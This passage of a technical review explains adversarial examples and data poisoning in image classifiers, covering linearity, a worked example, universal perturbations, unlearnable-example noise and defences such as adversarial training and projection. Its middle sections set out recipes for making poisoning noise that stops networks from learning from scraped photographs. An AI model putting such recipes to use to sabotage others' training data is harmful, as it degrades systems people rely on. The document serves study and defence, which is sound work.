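Both accounts are compatible with the linearity hypothesis. Overlapping and averaged features make networks vulnerable through the same dot products, and the accounts try to explain why the weights align with such fragile directions. Ilyas and colleagues offer another explanation, non-robust features, which places the cause in the data.

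The part of the 2014 hypothesis that holds up is narrower than the original claim but still useful. A near-linear response is enough to turn many tiny changes into a wrong answer whenever the slope is steep compared with the margin. Many networks are also close to linear at the distances where attacks operate, which is why FGSM works and why MALT can choose its targets in advance. But linearity cannot explain why one linear model keeps 84.8% accuracy under an attack that leaves another with 18.8%. It also only partly explains why a network overfits to a perturbation. Near-linearity explains how a faint pattern can outweigh the image it is added to, but only after training has matched the weights to that pattern.

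## Why is a perturbation such a strong training signal?

A network trained on perturbed images easily fits its weights to the perturbation, because the attack encodes the label in every pixel. For a linear model, this follows directly from the formula for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

### The label in every pixel

Call the model that supplies the gradients the teacher, and the new model that trains on the perturbed data the student. Suppose the teacher is a logistic regression with weights $w$, and the labels are $y = +1$ or $-1$. The gradient of its loss with respect to the input is

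$$\nabla_x L = -y \, p \, w$$

where $p$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the wrong label. This probability is always positive, so it has no effect on the signs. FGSM keeps only the signs, and the perturbation is therefore

$$\delta = -\varepsilon \, y \, \text{sign}(w)$$

The formula does not depend on the image, so every input in one class receives exactly the same pattern, and every input in the other class receives its negative. A targeted attack towards a label $t$ adds $+\varepsilon \, t \, \text{sign}(w)$. Dogs in photographs differ in colour, pose and background, but this pattern is identical in all of them, so hardly any other feature could be a more reliable clue to the label for a student.

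Goodfellow and colleagues showed such a pattern for a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Applying it to the images with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They noted that a person would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s.

### A worked example

The following dataset is invented for illustration, with as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Each input is

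$$x = y\mu + \text{noise}$$

with $n = 3{,}072$ pixels and two equally common classes. Every entry of $\mu$ is either $+a$ or $-a$, with $a = 0.01$. The noise is normal and independent in each pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single pixel says almost nothing about the class.

The teacher and the student both classify by the difference of class means. They subtract the average input labelled $-1$ from the average input labelled $+1$, and take the sign of the dot product between the result and a new input. With unlimited clean data, the difference is $2\mu$. Since all the entries of $\mu$ have the same size, the teacher's answer depends only on the sign of

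$$s = \sum_i \text{sign}(\mu_i) \, x_i$$

For a clean input with label $+1$, $s$ has mean $na = 30.7$ and standard deviation $0.25\sqrt{n} = 13.9$. The teacher is right whenever $s$ is positive, which happens with probability $\Phi(30.7/13.9) = \Phi(2.22)$, or 98.7%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

An attack on the teacher with a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031, changes each pixel by only an eighth as much as the noise does. But by the earlier dot-product argument, it shifts $s$ by $n\varepsilon = 96.4$ in the wrong direction, which is seven times the noise in $s$ and three times the class signal.

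**True labels.** The student trains on these perturbed inputs with their correct labels. The average value of pixel $i$ in class $y$ is now

$$y \, \text{sign}(\mu_i)(a - \varepsilon) = -0.021 \, y \, \text{sign}(\mu_i)$$

The student's weights therefore point exactly opposite to the teacher's. On new inputs perturbed in the same way, the student's average margin is $96.4 - 30.7 = 65.7$, or 4.74 standard deviations, and it makes about one mistake in a million. On clean inputs it always gives the opposite answer to the teacher, so it is right 1.3% of the time.

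With random target labels, we choose a target $t$ for each input by coin toss, perturb the input towards $t$, and label it $t$. Half of the inputs with any given label come from each true class, so their class signals $y\mu$ cancel in the average. This leaves $\varepsilon \, t \, \text{sign}(\mu_i)$, which points in the correct direction. The student trained on these inputs scores 98.7% on clean data.

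**Flipped labels.** With only two classes, pushing an input away from its true label is the same as pushing it towards the other one. This case therefore uses the same inputs as the true-label case, but with every label flipped. The difference of class means changes sign, and the student again reaches 98.7% on clean data. This resembles Ilyas and colleagues' experiment in which every dog was relabelled "cat".

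| Training data | Average pixel for label +1, times sign(μᵢ) | Accuracy on new data made the same way | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, true labels | +0.010 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Perturbed, true labels | −0.021 | almost 100% | 1.3% |
| The same perturbed inputs, flipped labels | +0.021 | almost 100% | 98.7% |
| Perturbed towards random targets, target labels | +0.031 | almost 100% | 98.7% |

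The second and third rows use identical inputs. The same noise either prevents the network from learning the real task or teaches it that task, depending on the labels paired with the noise.

The reversal in the true-label case happens when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $a$, because $a - \varepsilon$ is then negative. Here the threshold is about 2.5 of a pixel's 255 steps. When $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the class signal shrinks but keeps its sign, and the student still learns the right direction. At exactly $\varepsilon = a$, the two class means coincide and there is nothing to learn. In this model, the student learns the reversed direction exactly when the teacher misclassifies more than half of the perturbed inputs. With random targets, any positive $\varepsilon$ gives the correct direction, since the images' own class signals have already cancelled.

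### What the example leaves out

With a finite training set, the class means are themselves noisy. If $m$ is the size of the average pixel value in the table and the student sees $N$ inputs, its weights match the ideal direction only partly, and the 2.22 in the calculation above becomes roughly

$$\frac{2.22}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25^2/(N m^2)}}$$

With 100 clean inputs and true labels, this gives an accuracy of about 79% on the real task, compared with about 96% for 100 perturbed inputs and random target labels. The student does better with the random labels because the perturbations carry extra information from the teacher. The teacher learned the signs of $\mu$ from unlimited data, and each perturbation contains all 3,072 of them.

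Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph tend to vary together, so their noise cancels less than the $\sqrt{n}$ calculation assumes. A linear student also has only one direction to choose, whereas a deep network could in principle learn to use the pattern where it is present and the image where it is absent. Its failure on clean images would then be milder than a complete reversal. Liu and colleagues' network, for example, was close to guessing. Feng and colleagues' MNIST network got almost every clean digit wrong, which looks much more like the reversal, though they made their perturbations differently.

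The example also gives every pixel the same small amount of information, so the attack can reverse all of it. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, analysed a similar model with one strong feature, whose average is $\pm 1$, and $d$ weak features, whose averages are $\pm\eta$. The attacker can shift each feature by $2\eta$, enough to reverse the weak ones but not the strong one. The best classifier for the shifted data has this accuracy on the original data, where $\sigma$ is the noise in each feature:

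$$\Phi\left(\frac{1 - d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + d\eta^2}}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and 10,000 weak features, the formula gives the student an accuracy of 50%, compared with 92% for the best classifier trained on clean data. The strong feature keeps the student above chance when there are fewer weak features, but the student does worse than chance when there are more.

The teacher becomes vulnerable to attack at the same threshold. In a model of the same kind, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) finds that an ordinary classifier gets fewer than half of the attacked inputs right once $d$ reaches $1/\eta^2$. An earlier paper, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), makes the underlying point that if a classifier uses such features to improve its standard accuracy, an adversary can use the same information to lower its accuracy under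 attack.

Tao and colleagues also considered shifting the weak features the other way, so that they agree more strongly with the true label. The student then relies on them too much, and its clean accuracy in the same setting falls from 92% to 90%. They proved that this shift always does less harm than the reversal. In the worked example it would do no harm, because strengthening every pixel equally leaves the direction of the weights unchanged.

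### Do deep networks share patterns across images?

A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so FGSM no longer produces a single fixed pattern. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the smallest perturbations that fool the network on different images are strongly correlated and span only a low-dimensional subspace of the input space. The subspaces of different networks are also aligned.

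Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, studied how networks use such shared directions. For each class, they moved many images to the class's decision boundary and measured how the boundary curved there. Averaging over the images gave a few strongly curved directions and many flat ones. Moving an image along the flat directions hardly affected the output, but moving it along the curved ones could push nearly any image into or out of the class, depending on the sign of the curvature. For one CIFAR-10 network, adding a mild diamond-striped pattern to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the pattern had much the same effect on other images.

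They found that the score for a class is approximately a sum of two parts:

$$F(x) \approx G(\text{component of } x \text{ along the direction}) + H(\text{the rest of } x)$$

Because of this, the pattern adds about the same amount to the score whatever the image shows, as it would in a linear model. Unlike a straight line, though, $G$ is roughly symmetric, so subtracting the stripes works about as well as adding them. The class in these networks depends more on which pattern is present than on its sign, whereas in the worked example the label is the sign of a single pattern. Jetley and colleagues suggest that this comes from natural images, where contrast often reverses. For example, a black bird and a white bird are both birds, and both may appear against a blue sky.

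Jetley and colleagues then kept only the components of each image along chosen directions. In many cases, relatively few curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy. Perturbations from several attacks, including FGSM, were concentrated in the same directions. They concluded that networks are most vulnerable along the directions they use to classify.

For a linear classifier, the direction used to classify is by definition also the most vulnerable to attack. The classifier's answer depends only on $w \cdot x$, so keeping only the component of $x$ along $w$ doesn't change the answer, and $w$ is also the best direction for an attack of limited L2 length. Deep networks behave similarly, with directions that many images share, which is more informative because it isn't true by definition.

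In a second test, Jetley and colleagues restricted the attack itself. They used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer by repeatedly stepping to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation. DeepFool needed large perturbations when confined to a subspace that held little of the images' recognisable content, but small ones were enough when the subspace captured the visible object. This is some evidence against boundary tilting, which predicts that the smallest successful perturbations use directions in which images barely vary. It isn't decisive, because enlarging a subspace always lets in more of the image and can never make the smallest successful perturbation larger.

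If attacks and classification use the same directions, removing those directions should lower accuracy as well as weaken attacks. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before giving them to AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and perturbations made for the original network changed the answer for 41.65% of the images, down from 100%. Making the same perturbations ten times as strong reversed most of this apparent gain in robustness, raising the rate to 88.30%, though their norm was still only about 1.5% of the images' norm.

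They also advised caution about calling this overfitting. Accuracy on training and test images was nearly identical along the most vulnerable directions, and diverged only as less sensitive directions were added.

### When the perturbation outweighs the image

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, measured more directly which part of a perturbed image determines the output. They gave a network the image alone, the perturbation alone, and the sum of the two, and recorded all the class scores (logits) each time. They correlated the logits for the sum with those for each part. A correlation near 1 means that the part accounts for nearly the whole pattern of scores.

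To check the method, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random ImageNet pairs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs, and the higher correlation identified that photograph 96% of the time. In the other 555, the sum's class matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together.

They compared two kinds of perturbation. A per-image perturbation is computed for one image, as in ordinary PGD. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the answer for most images. For a linear two-class model the two kinds are almost the same thing, since the attack depends only on the label. For deep networks they turned out to behave very differently. Their *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) gives these correlations for one image on each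 of three networks:

| Perturbation | VGG19, lorikeet: image / perturbation | ResNet-152, space shuttle: image / perturbation | AlexNet, water tower: image / perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Per-image, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
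| Per-image, untargeted | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

Under a targeted universal perturbation, the photograph has almost no influence on the scores. VGG19 classified the lorikeet as a sea lion with 100% confidence, and its scores closely followed those for the perturbation alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a universal perturbation contains features and that "images behave like noise" to it, whereas the perturbation is usually described as the noise. The follow-up *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) found that even for untargeted universal perturbations, the average logits over all attacked images are roughly proportional to those for the perturbation alone.

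If the images are only background noise, any varied photographs should work for making the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues made targeted universal perturbations for VGG16, a similar network, using photographs from either ImageNet or COCO, an unrelated collection. The perturbations made the network assign 75.0% and 75.1% of ImageNet test images, respectively, to the target class. Plain white backgrounds did not work. The network classified the resulting pattern alone as a sea lion, but adding the pattern to real images made VGG19 classify only 0.1% of them as sea lions. A pattern overrides photographs only if it has been optimised against varied images. Some photographs also keep their labels under the same kind of attack, such as one of a pineapple, which had a correlation of 0.85 for the image and 0.28 for the perturbation.

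Per-image perturbations change the answer without dominating the scores. On their own they look like noise to the network, and Zhang and colleagues think they form features only in combination with their image. The correlations support this. In an exactly linear network, the logits for the sum would be the sum of the logits, apart from a fixed offset. If the two parts were uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations would then add up to about 1. For VGG19 the total is 0.91 with the targeted universal perturbation but only 0.45 with the targeted per-image one. (This is a rough check, because a per-image perturbation depends on its image and their logits may be correlated.)

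The perturbations that taught Ilyas and colleagues' network to recognise clean photographs were per-image ones. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated the random-target experiment with both per-image and universal perturbations, using a ten-class version of ImageNet. The best accuracy on clean images was 74.5% with per-image perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, where guessing would give 10%.

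The result is surprising because the universal patterns look more meaningful to people. When magnified, they show shapes like dog heads and birds, and they keep some of their effect when shifted across the image. Per-image perturbations look like static, and their success falls to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues also varied how many images each perturbation had to work on. Clean accuracy fell from 74.5% with one image to 57.4% with eight, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256.

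One likely reason is that a universal pattern is too easy to learn. If the same few shapes always accompany the label "bird", the student can fit its training data by detecting those shapes and ignoring everything else that distinguishes birds. Per-image perturbations vary, so the student has to learn many weak clues, and more of those clues also occur in clean photographs. This difference can't arise in the worked example, because the one fixed pattern contains all the information about the classes.

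## Can noise make a network learn nothing about the images?

Unlearnable examples pair a fixed perturbation with the true label. Researchers make them mainly to keep scraped photographs from being useful, so they count low accuracy on clean test images as success. The simplest kind needs no gradients. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) drew one random pattern for each CIFAR-10 class, within a budget of 8/255, and added it to every training image in that class. ResNet-18 then scored 10.03% on clean test images, which is chance. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used random noise with the same budget but drew a new pattern for every image, and the network still scored 90.52%. The two kinds of noise obscure the photographs about equally, but only the per-class noise identifies the label.

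A pattern shared by a whole class is easy to find by averaging the images in that class. Most research therefore concerns noise that differs from image to image but still predicts the label.

### Three ways to make the noise

The last layer of Feng and colleagues' noise generator, $g_\xi$, keeps every value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the noise always stays within the budget. The aim is to find the generator that does the most harm to a classifier trained on its output:

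$$\max_\xi \sum_{(x,y)} L(\theta^*(\xi), x, y) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\xi) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L(\theta, x + g_\xi(x), y)$$

The first loss is on clean images and the second is on perturbed ones. Solving this exactly would take a complete training run for every candidate generator, so Feng and colleagues approximate it:

1. Train a new classifier on perturbed images, with the generator fixed, and save its weights at every step.
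2. Go back to each saved set of weights and take one trial training step on perturbed images.
3. Measure the resulting classifier's loss on clean images, and adjust the generator to raise that loss.
4. Start again with a new classifier, 500 times in all.

The trial step links the two losses. The generator does not alter the clean images, so it can affect the clean loss only through what the classifier learns from the noise. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell suddenly once the budget exceeded 0.15.

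Huang and colleagues' min-min method drops the clean loss and alternates between two stages. First, the helper network, which starts with random weights, trains on ten batches of perturbed images. Then 20 PGD steps adjust each image's noise to lower the helper's loss. The stages repeat until the helper misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed training images. On CIFAR-10, the whole process takes about 60% as long as an ordinary training run.

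A new network trained on images with this error-minimising noise learns the noise because it is easier to learn than the photographs. The network starts with random weights and a high loss, even though the noise lowered the helper's loss, so it has to learn something to bring its own loss down. The reasoning behind the noise was that a network learns nothing from an image with almost no loss, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the new network's loss starts high.

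Fowl and colleagues use ordinary adversarial examples. They train ResNet-18 on clean images, freeze it, and attack each training image with 250 steps of PGD. The attack pushes the frozen network's prediction either away from the image's true class or towards a wrong class chosen by a fixed rule. They then train a new network on the perturbed images with their true labels.

| Method and dataset | Budget (L-infinity) | Perturbed training data | New perturbed data | Clean test images | Clean test images after ordinary training |
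| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 95.62% (noise alone) | 95.15% (noise alone) | 0.25% | 99.32% |
| Feng and colleagues, two-class ImageNet | 0.1 | 88.87% (noise alone) | 93.00% (noise alone) | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Feng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 78.57% (noise alone) | 72.98% (noise alone) | 28.77% | 77.28% |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | above 99% (helper network) | not reported | 19.93% | 94.77% |
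| Fowl and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.99% | not reported | 6.25% | 94.56% |

None of the three papers reports accuracy on new images that contain the same kind of noise, which would best separate memorising from taking a shortcut. The closest substitute is Liu and colleagues' 96.36% in the shuffled test. Huang and colleagues ran a related check with per-class noise, adding one class's pattern to clean test images from other classes. The pattern switched the network's answer at a high rate (roughly three quarters of the time) only when at least 80% of the training images had carried such noise.

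In the starkest result, Fowl and colleagues' network classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbation. It did no better on these clean training images than on test images, so it shows no sign of having memorised them. The noise also works on architectures other than the one used to make it, with VGG19 scoring 10.98% and DenseNet-121 scoring 7.16%. Feng and colleagues' MNIST noise also sharply reduced the accuracy of random forests and support vector machines, which are not neural networks.

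Huang and colleagues had also tried per-image adversarial examples, but networks still learned well from them, probably because the attack was weaker, with 20 steps of PGD. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, accuracy on clean images fell from 76.35% with one-step FGSM noise to 16.53% with 50 steps of PGD, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. Noise made by attacking an adversarially trained network was nearly harmless, leaving accuracy at 81.79%.

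The choice of target also affects clean accuracy. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, untargeted attacks, which only move images away from their true class, left clean accuracy at 36.63%, while attacks with a fixed target for each class cut it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attacks pushed images into relatively few classes. The resulting patterns would then be poor clues to the label, so a network would be less likely to rely on them.

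### Correct labels that teach shifted ones

Nakkiran (2019) had predicted this kind of failure two years earlier in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, without running a new experiment. The deduction starts from a result by Ilyas and colleagues, who perturbed images of each class $Y$ towards the next class, $Y+1$, and labelled them $Y+1$. A network trained on these images reached 43.7% accuracy on clean images.

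Now subtract one from every label in that training set. The images do not change, and the names of the classes make no difference to training, so the new network must behave in the same way with its answers renamed:

$$\text{train on } (X^{Y \to Y+1},\, Y+1) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{predict } Y$$
$$\text{train on } (X^{Y \to Y+1},\, Y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{predict } Y-1$$

Although the second training set has correct labels, a network trained on it should label cats as birds and dogs as deer. Based on the original figures, this should happen in 43.7% of cases. The argument holds for any attack that shifts classes by a fixed rule, and Nakkiran expected it to extend to any permutation of the labels.

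Fowl and colleagues tested the prediction directly in their targeted experiment, which used correct labels and a shift of three classes instead of one. Their network's mistakes on clean images followed the pattern of the attack. If the attack had perturbed dogs towards "cat", the network classified clean cats as dogs, because it had learned to associate cat features with the label "dog". This supports the deduction, but they show the result as a heatmap and give no success rate to compare with 43.7%.

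Feng and colleagues also trained a version of their generator to shift the network's labels in a chosen way. The network labeled 79.7% of the clean MNIST test digits as the next digit up and 1.48% correctly. Because the generator was trained to cause this shift, the result shows that noise can permute the labels, but not that ordinary adversarial examples do so.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the attack. When Nakkiran repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, the network gave clean images their true label 23.7% of the time and the next class's label 40.4% of the time. By the same renaming, a network trained on those images with correct labels would be right 40.4% of the time. Fowl and colleagues' network, trained on images from a 250-step targeted attack with the same budget, was right only 7.25% of the time.

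These networks have learned something about the images. Fowl and colleagues took their perturbed training set and replaced each true label with the attacked network's prediction. Clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when they used the network's full set of class probabilities, and to 78.98% when they used only its top class. To check that the labels alone were not responsible, they had the same network label photographs of house numbers and trained on those instead, which gave only about 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

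The two main kinds of noise cause failure in different ways. Training on adversarial examples teaches the network to associate real features with the wrong labels, so its accuracy on clean images falls below chance. Error-minimising noise gives the network a pattern that is absent from clean images, and accuracy usually stays near chance or somewhat above it.

### Linear separability

Feng and colleagues attributed their result to linearity inside the network, but Yu and colleagues' test showed that the noise itself is almost linearly separable, meaning a linear classifier can assign nearly every pattern to its class. The networks used to make the noise had ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, so Yu and colleagues repeated the test with smooth tanh units. The linear classifier still fitted between 92.7% and 100% of the patterns.

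To find out whether separability is enough to cause the failure, they built noise that never involved a neural network:

1. Give each class its own corner of a high-dimensional cube.
2. Scatter random points around each corner, one point for each training image.
3. Turn every coordinate of a point into an 8×8 block of identical pixels, and arrange the blocks into an image.
4. Shrink the result to an imperceptible size and add it to a photograph of the matching class.

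ResNet-18 trained on this data scored 13.54% on clean CIFAR-10 images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet it scored 11.0%, down from 79.7%. The noise took under three seconds to make, while error-minimising noise and adversarial examples each took around an hour on CIFAR-10.

Linearly separable noise does not always prevent a network from learning about the images, although Yu and colleagues concluded that separability is sufficient. When they left out the blocks and generated the noise for each pixel separately, the noise remained separable but test accuracy stayed high. Their training used random cropping and flipping, which move a fine pattern out of alignment. Large blocks still mostly overlap after a small shift, which probably explains the difference.

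Per-class random noise is another awkward case. It is linearly separable by construction, since each class has one pattern, but Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) found in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* that its effect varied widely between architectures. Noise with an L2 length of 1 cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 18.45%, but VGG-19 still reached 81.98% and EfficientNet 86.89%. At half that length, even ResNet-18 learned normally and scored 93.76%. A deep network will therefore not necessarily learn such noise before it learns the photographs, even though a linear classifier can separate the noise perfectly.

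The same paper introduced noise that works without being linearly separable. In autoregressive noise, each pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels before it. With a 3×3 window, the rule is:

$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \cdots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}$$

Each class has its own set of weights $\beta$ for each colour channel. The program fills the first two rows and columns with random values, uses the rule to fill in the rest, then discards the starting values and scales the pattern to the budget. Every image in a class therefore gets different noise generated by the same rule.

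A convolutional network can detect the rule easily. A filter with entries $\beta_8, \ldots, \beta_1, -1$ outputs zero everywhere on noise that follows that class's rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly.

A linear classifier has no such method. The random starting values are as likely to be positive as negative, so any pattern and its negative are equally likely within a class. The average pattern is therefore zero for every class, and a linear classifier has no difference between averages to use. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to the noise and got 39.58% training accuracy, compared with 53.88% for clean CIFAR-10 images and almost 100% for every other kind of noise they tried.

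A ResNet-18 trained on images with autoregressive noise reached only 11.75% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Halving the noise's L2 length from 1 to 0.5 raised accuracy only to 14.28%. Noise generated with the same ten sets of weights also reduced accuracy on two other ten-class datasets, to 6.77% on SVHN (house numbers) and 11.65% on STL-10 (photographs).

This is hard to explain by linearity. If a network responded exactly linearly to the noise, a pattern and its negative would push its scores in opposite directions, so the network could not learn to give both the same label. Networks that learn autoregressive noise must be using their non-linearity. Jetley and colleagues' networks similarly responded to stripes of either sign.

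Yu and colleagues' experiments with synthetic noise show that linearly separable patterns can cause the whole effect when they survive cropping and suit the network. Experiments with autoregressive noise show that linear separability is not necessary. The effective kinds of noise are all easier for the network to learn than the content of the photographs, and for a convolutional network they include some patterns that are not linear. "Easy to learn" is a vaguer explanation than "linearly separable", and nobody has reduced it to a single measurement that predicts which noise will work on which network.

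### Features the network learns anyway

A network that scores 10% on clean images may still have learned a good deal about them, because its last layer might not use what the earlier layers detect. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this in 2023 by freezing every layer except the last and training a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. They did this with the weights saved after each epoch and reported the best result. For comparison, a ResNet-18 with random weights scored 35.97%.

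| Noise in the original training set | Best clean accuracy with a new last layer |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial examples | 69.99% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 43.31% |
| Error-minimising, per image | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 34.09% |

With adversarial examples, the features kept improving throughout training, as expected if the noise itself contains real features under the wrong labels. Useful features also appeared in the first few epochs with random and autoregressive noise, but they then deteriorated as the network came to rely on the noise. Huang and colleagues had already noticed that stopping training early counteracts per-class random noise.

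The network learned almost nothing about the images only when it was trained with per-class error-minimising noise, which left it with features slightly worse than random ones. Most other kinds of noise only hide what the network has learned. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that this undermines the claim that the noise protects privacy, since the trained weights still contain information about the original photographs.

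The practical threat is smaller than it may appear from the table, because the method needs 5,000 clean images, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Fowl and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on that many clean images and got 82.30% accuracy, well above anything in the table. Anyone with that much clean data would do better to discard the perturbed images than to salvage features from them in this way.

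Huang and colleagues' tests on faces show why it is hard to stop a network from learning useful features. They perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a training set of 10,575 people. The trained network correctly identified only 16% of clean test photographs of those 50, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still tell fairly well whether two photographs of people from the 50 showed the same person, because it had learned good facial features from the other 10,525. This ability fell to near chance only when they perturbed the entire training set.

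### Removing the effect

Adversarial training is the most general remedy, since its attack can reverse a faint pattern that the network starts to rely on. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2023 paper compares it with a cheaper method, orthogonal projection. They fit a linear classifier to the perturbed images, which gives one weight vector per class, and then remove those ten directions from every image before training the real network. These are their accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images:

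| Noise | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.03% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Error-minimising, per image | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Adversarial examples | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
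| One altered pixel per class | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |

Projection works best when every image in a class has the same pattern. It does little against adversarial examples, even though a linear classifier can separate their noise perfectly once the photographs are removed. The classifier used for projection receives the noise and photographs together, and evidently fails to isolate the noise.

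Adversarial training fails on the one-pixel noise because the altered pixel changes by far more than 8/255, so the attack cannot undo it. Combining the altered pixel with error-minimising noise defeats both adversarial training and projection, with accuracies of 12.22% and 39.43% respectively.

Adversarial training can restore clean accuracy even when the clean photograph lies outside the budget around the perturbed one, so that the network can't effectively train on it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) used autoregressive noise with an L2 length of 1, but adversarial training with an L2 budget of only 0.5 brought clean accuracy back to 81.27%, about the same as adversarial training on clean data. A budget of 0.25 gave 57.08%. The attack used in training apparently only has to weaken the pattern enough to make it unreliable, not remove it.

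*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) tried to close this gap with a min-min-max problem, choosing noise that keeps the loss low even when an adversary perturbs the images further. But the 2023 comparison found that adversarial training with three-step PGD reached 87.07% accuracy on that data, as good as on clean images. The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it is about seven points less accurate than ordinary training on clean data. The drop is much larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for ResNet-50.

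Data augmentation, which randomly alters the images during training, is much less reliable. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised clean accuracy from 19.93% to 58.51% for Huang and colleagues' per-image noise, but only from 16.42% to 17.63% for their per-class noise. Against targeted adversarial examples, Fowl and colleagues reported accuracies of 15.86% with Mixup and 11.94% with Gaussian smoothing, which blurs away fine detail. Mixup had no effect on autoregressive noise, with accuracy at 11.40%. Making this noise fainter doesn't help, because a filter that gives zero for a pattern also gives zero for a fainter copy.

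The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may affect how much harm very sparse noise does. Chaudhury and Yamasaki (2020), in *Investigating Generalization in Neural Networks Under Optimally Evolved Training Perturbations*, altered five pixels per class in SVHN and cut a network's clean accuracy from 93.5% to 9.3%. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent were much less affected by such changes than those trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight. Stochastic gradient descent is not a general defence, since Huang and colleagues' networks failed despite being trained with it, with momentum added.

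Adding clean data restores accuracy quickly. When 20% of Huang and colleagues' training images were clean, the network scored 86.85%, compared with 84.30% for training on the clean 20% alone. The other 80% of the images added only about 2.5 points, so the noise was still effective. The network had learned to use the photograph when there was no noise, which the linear student in the worked example could not do. Perturbed images can also lower accuracy. With 5% clean data and 95% autoregressive data, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' network averaged 62.69%, compared with 74.97% for the clean images alone.

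Perturbing a single class mainly reduces accuracy on that class. Yu and colleagues' network had 2.7% accuracy on the perturbed class and 94.7% on the other nine. It had learned to identify the perturbed class by its noise, so it almost never chose that class for a clean image.

A person who wants to protect photographs can't count on everyone else's data being perturbed too. They also can't change the noise after publication, while a scraper can wait for a better training method, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out. A scraper can also screen for some kinds of noise before training. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes fitting a simple network to a suspicious dataset. A linear model can fit only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10, so a much higher figure suggests tampering. Autoregressive noise seems hard to detect with a purely linear test.

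New noise, such as Liu and colleagues' in 2026, still defeats ordinary training, but that only shows it works against someone who takes no precautions. None of the methods compared here passes a harder test, which requires the noise to stay faint, withstand adversarial training and still work when a scraper has some clean images.

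## When does training on wrongly labelled perturbed images teach the real task?

When Fowl and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples with their true labels, the networks had very low accuracy on clean images. Labelling the examples with the attacked network's wrong answers instead largely restored that accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues had reported this second effect in 2019, and other groups have since reproduced it, so the dispute is about the explanation. The perturbations may contain patterns that predict the class in natural images, or the new network may learn something else, such as traces of visible content or the attacked network's behaviour.

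### Useful features and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $-1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \, f(x)] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

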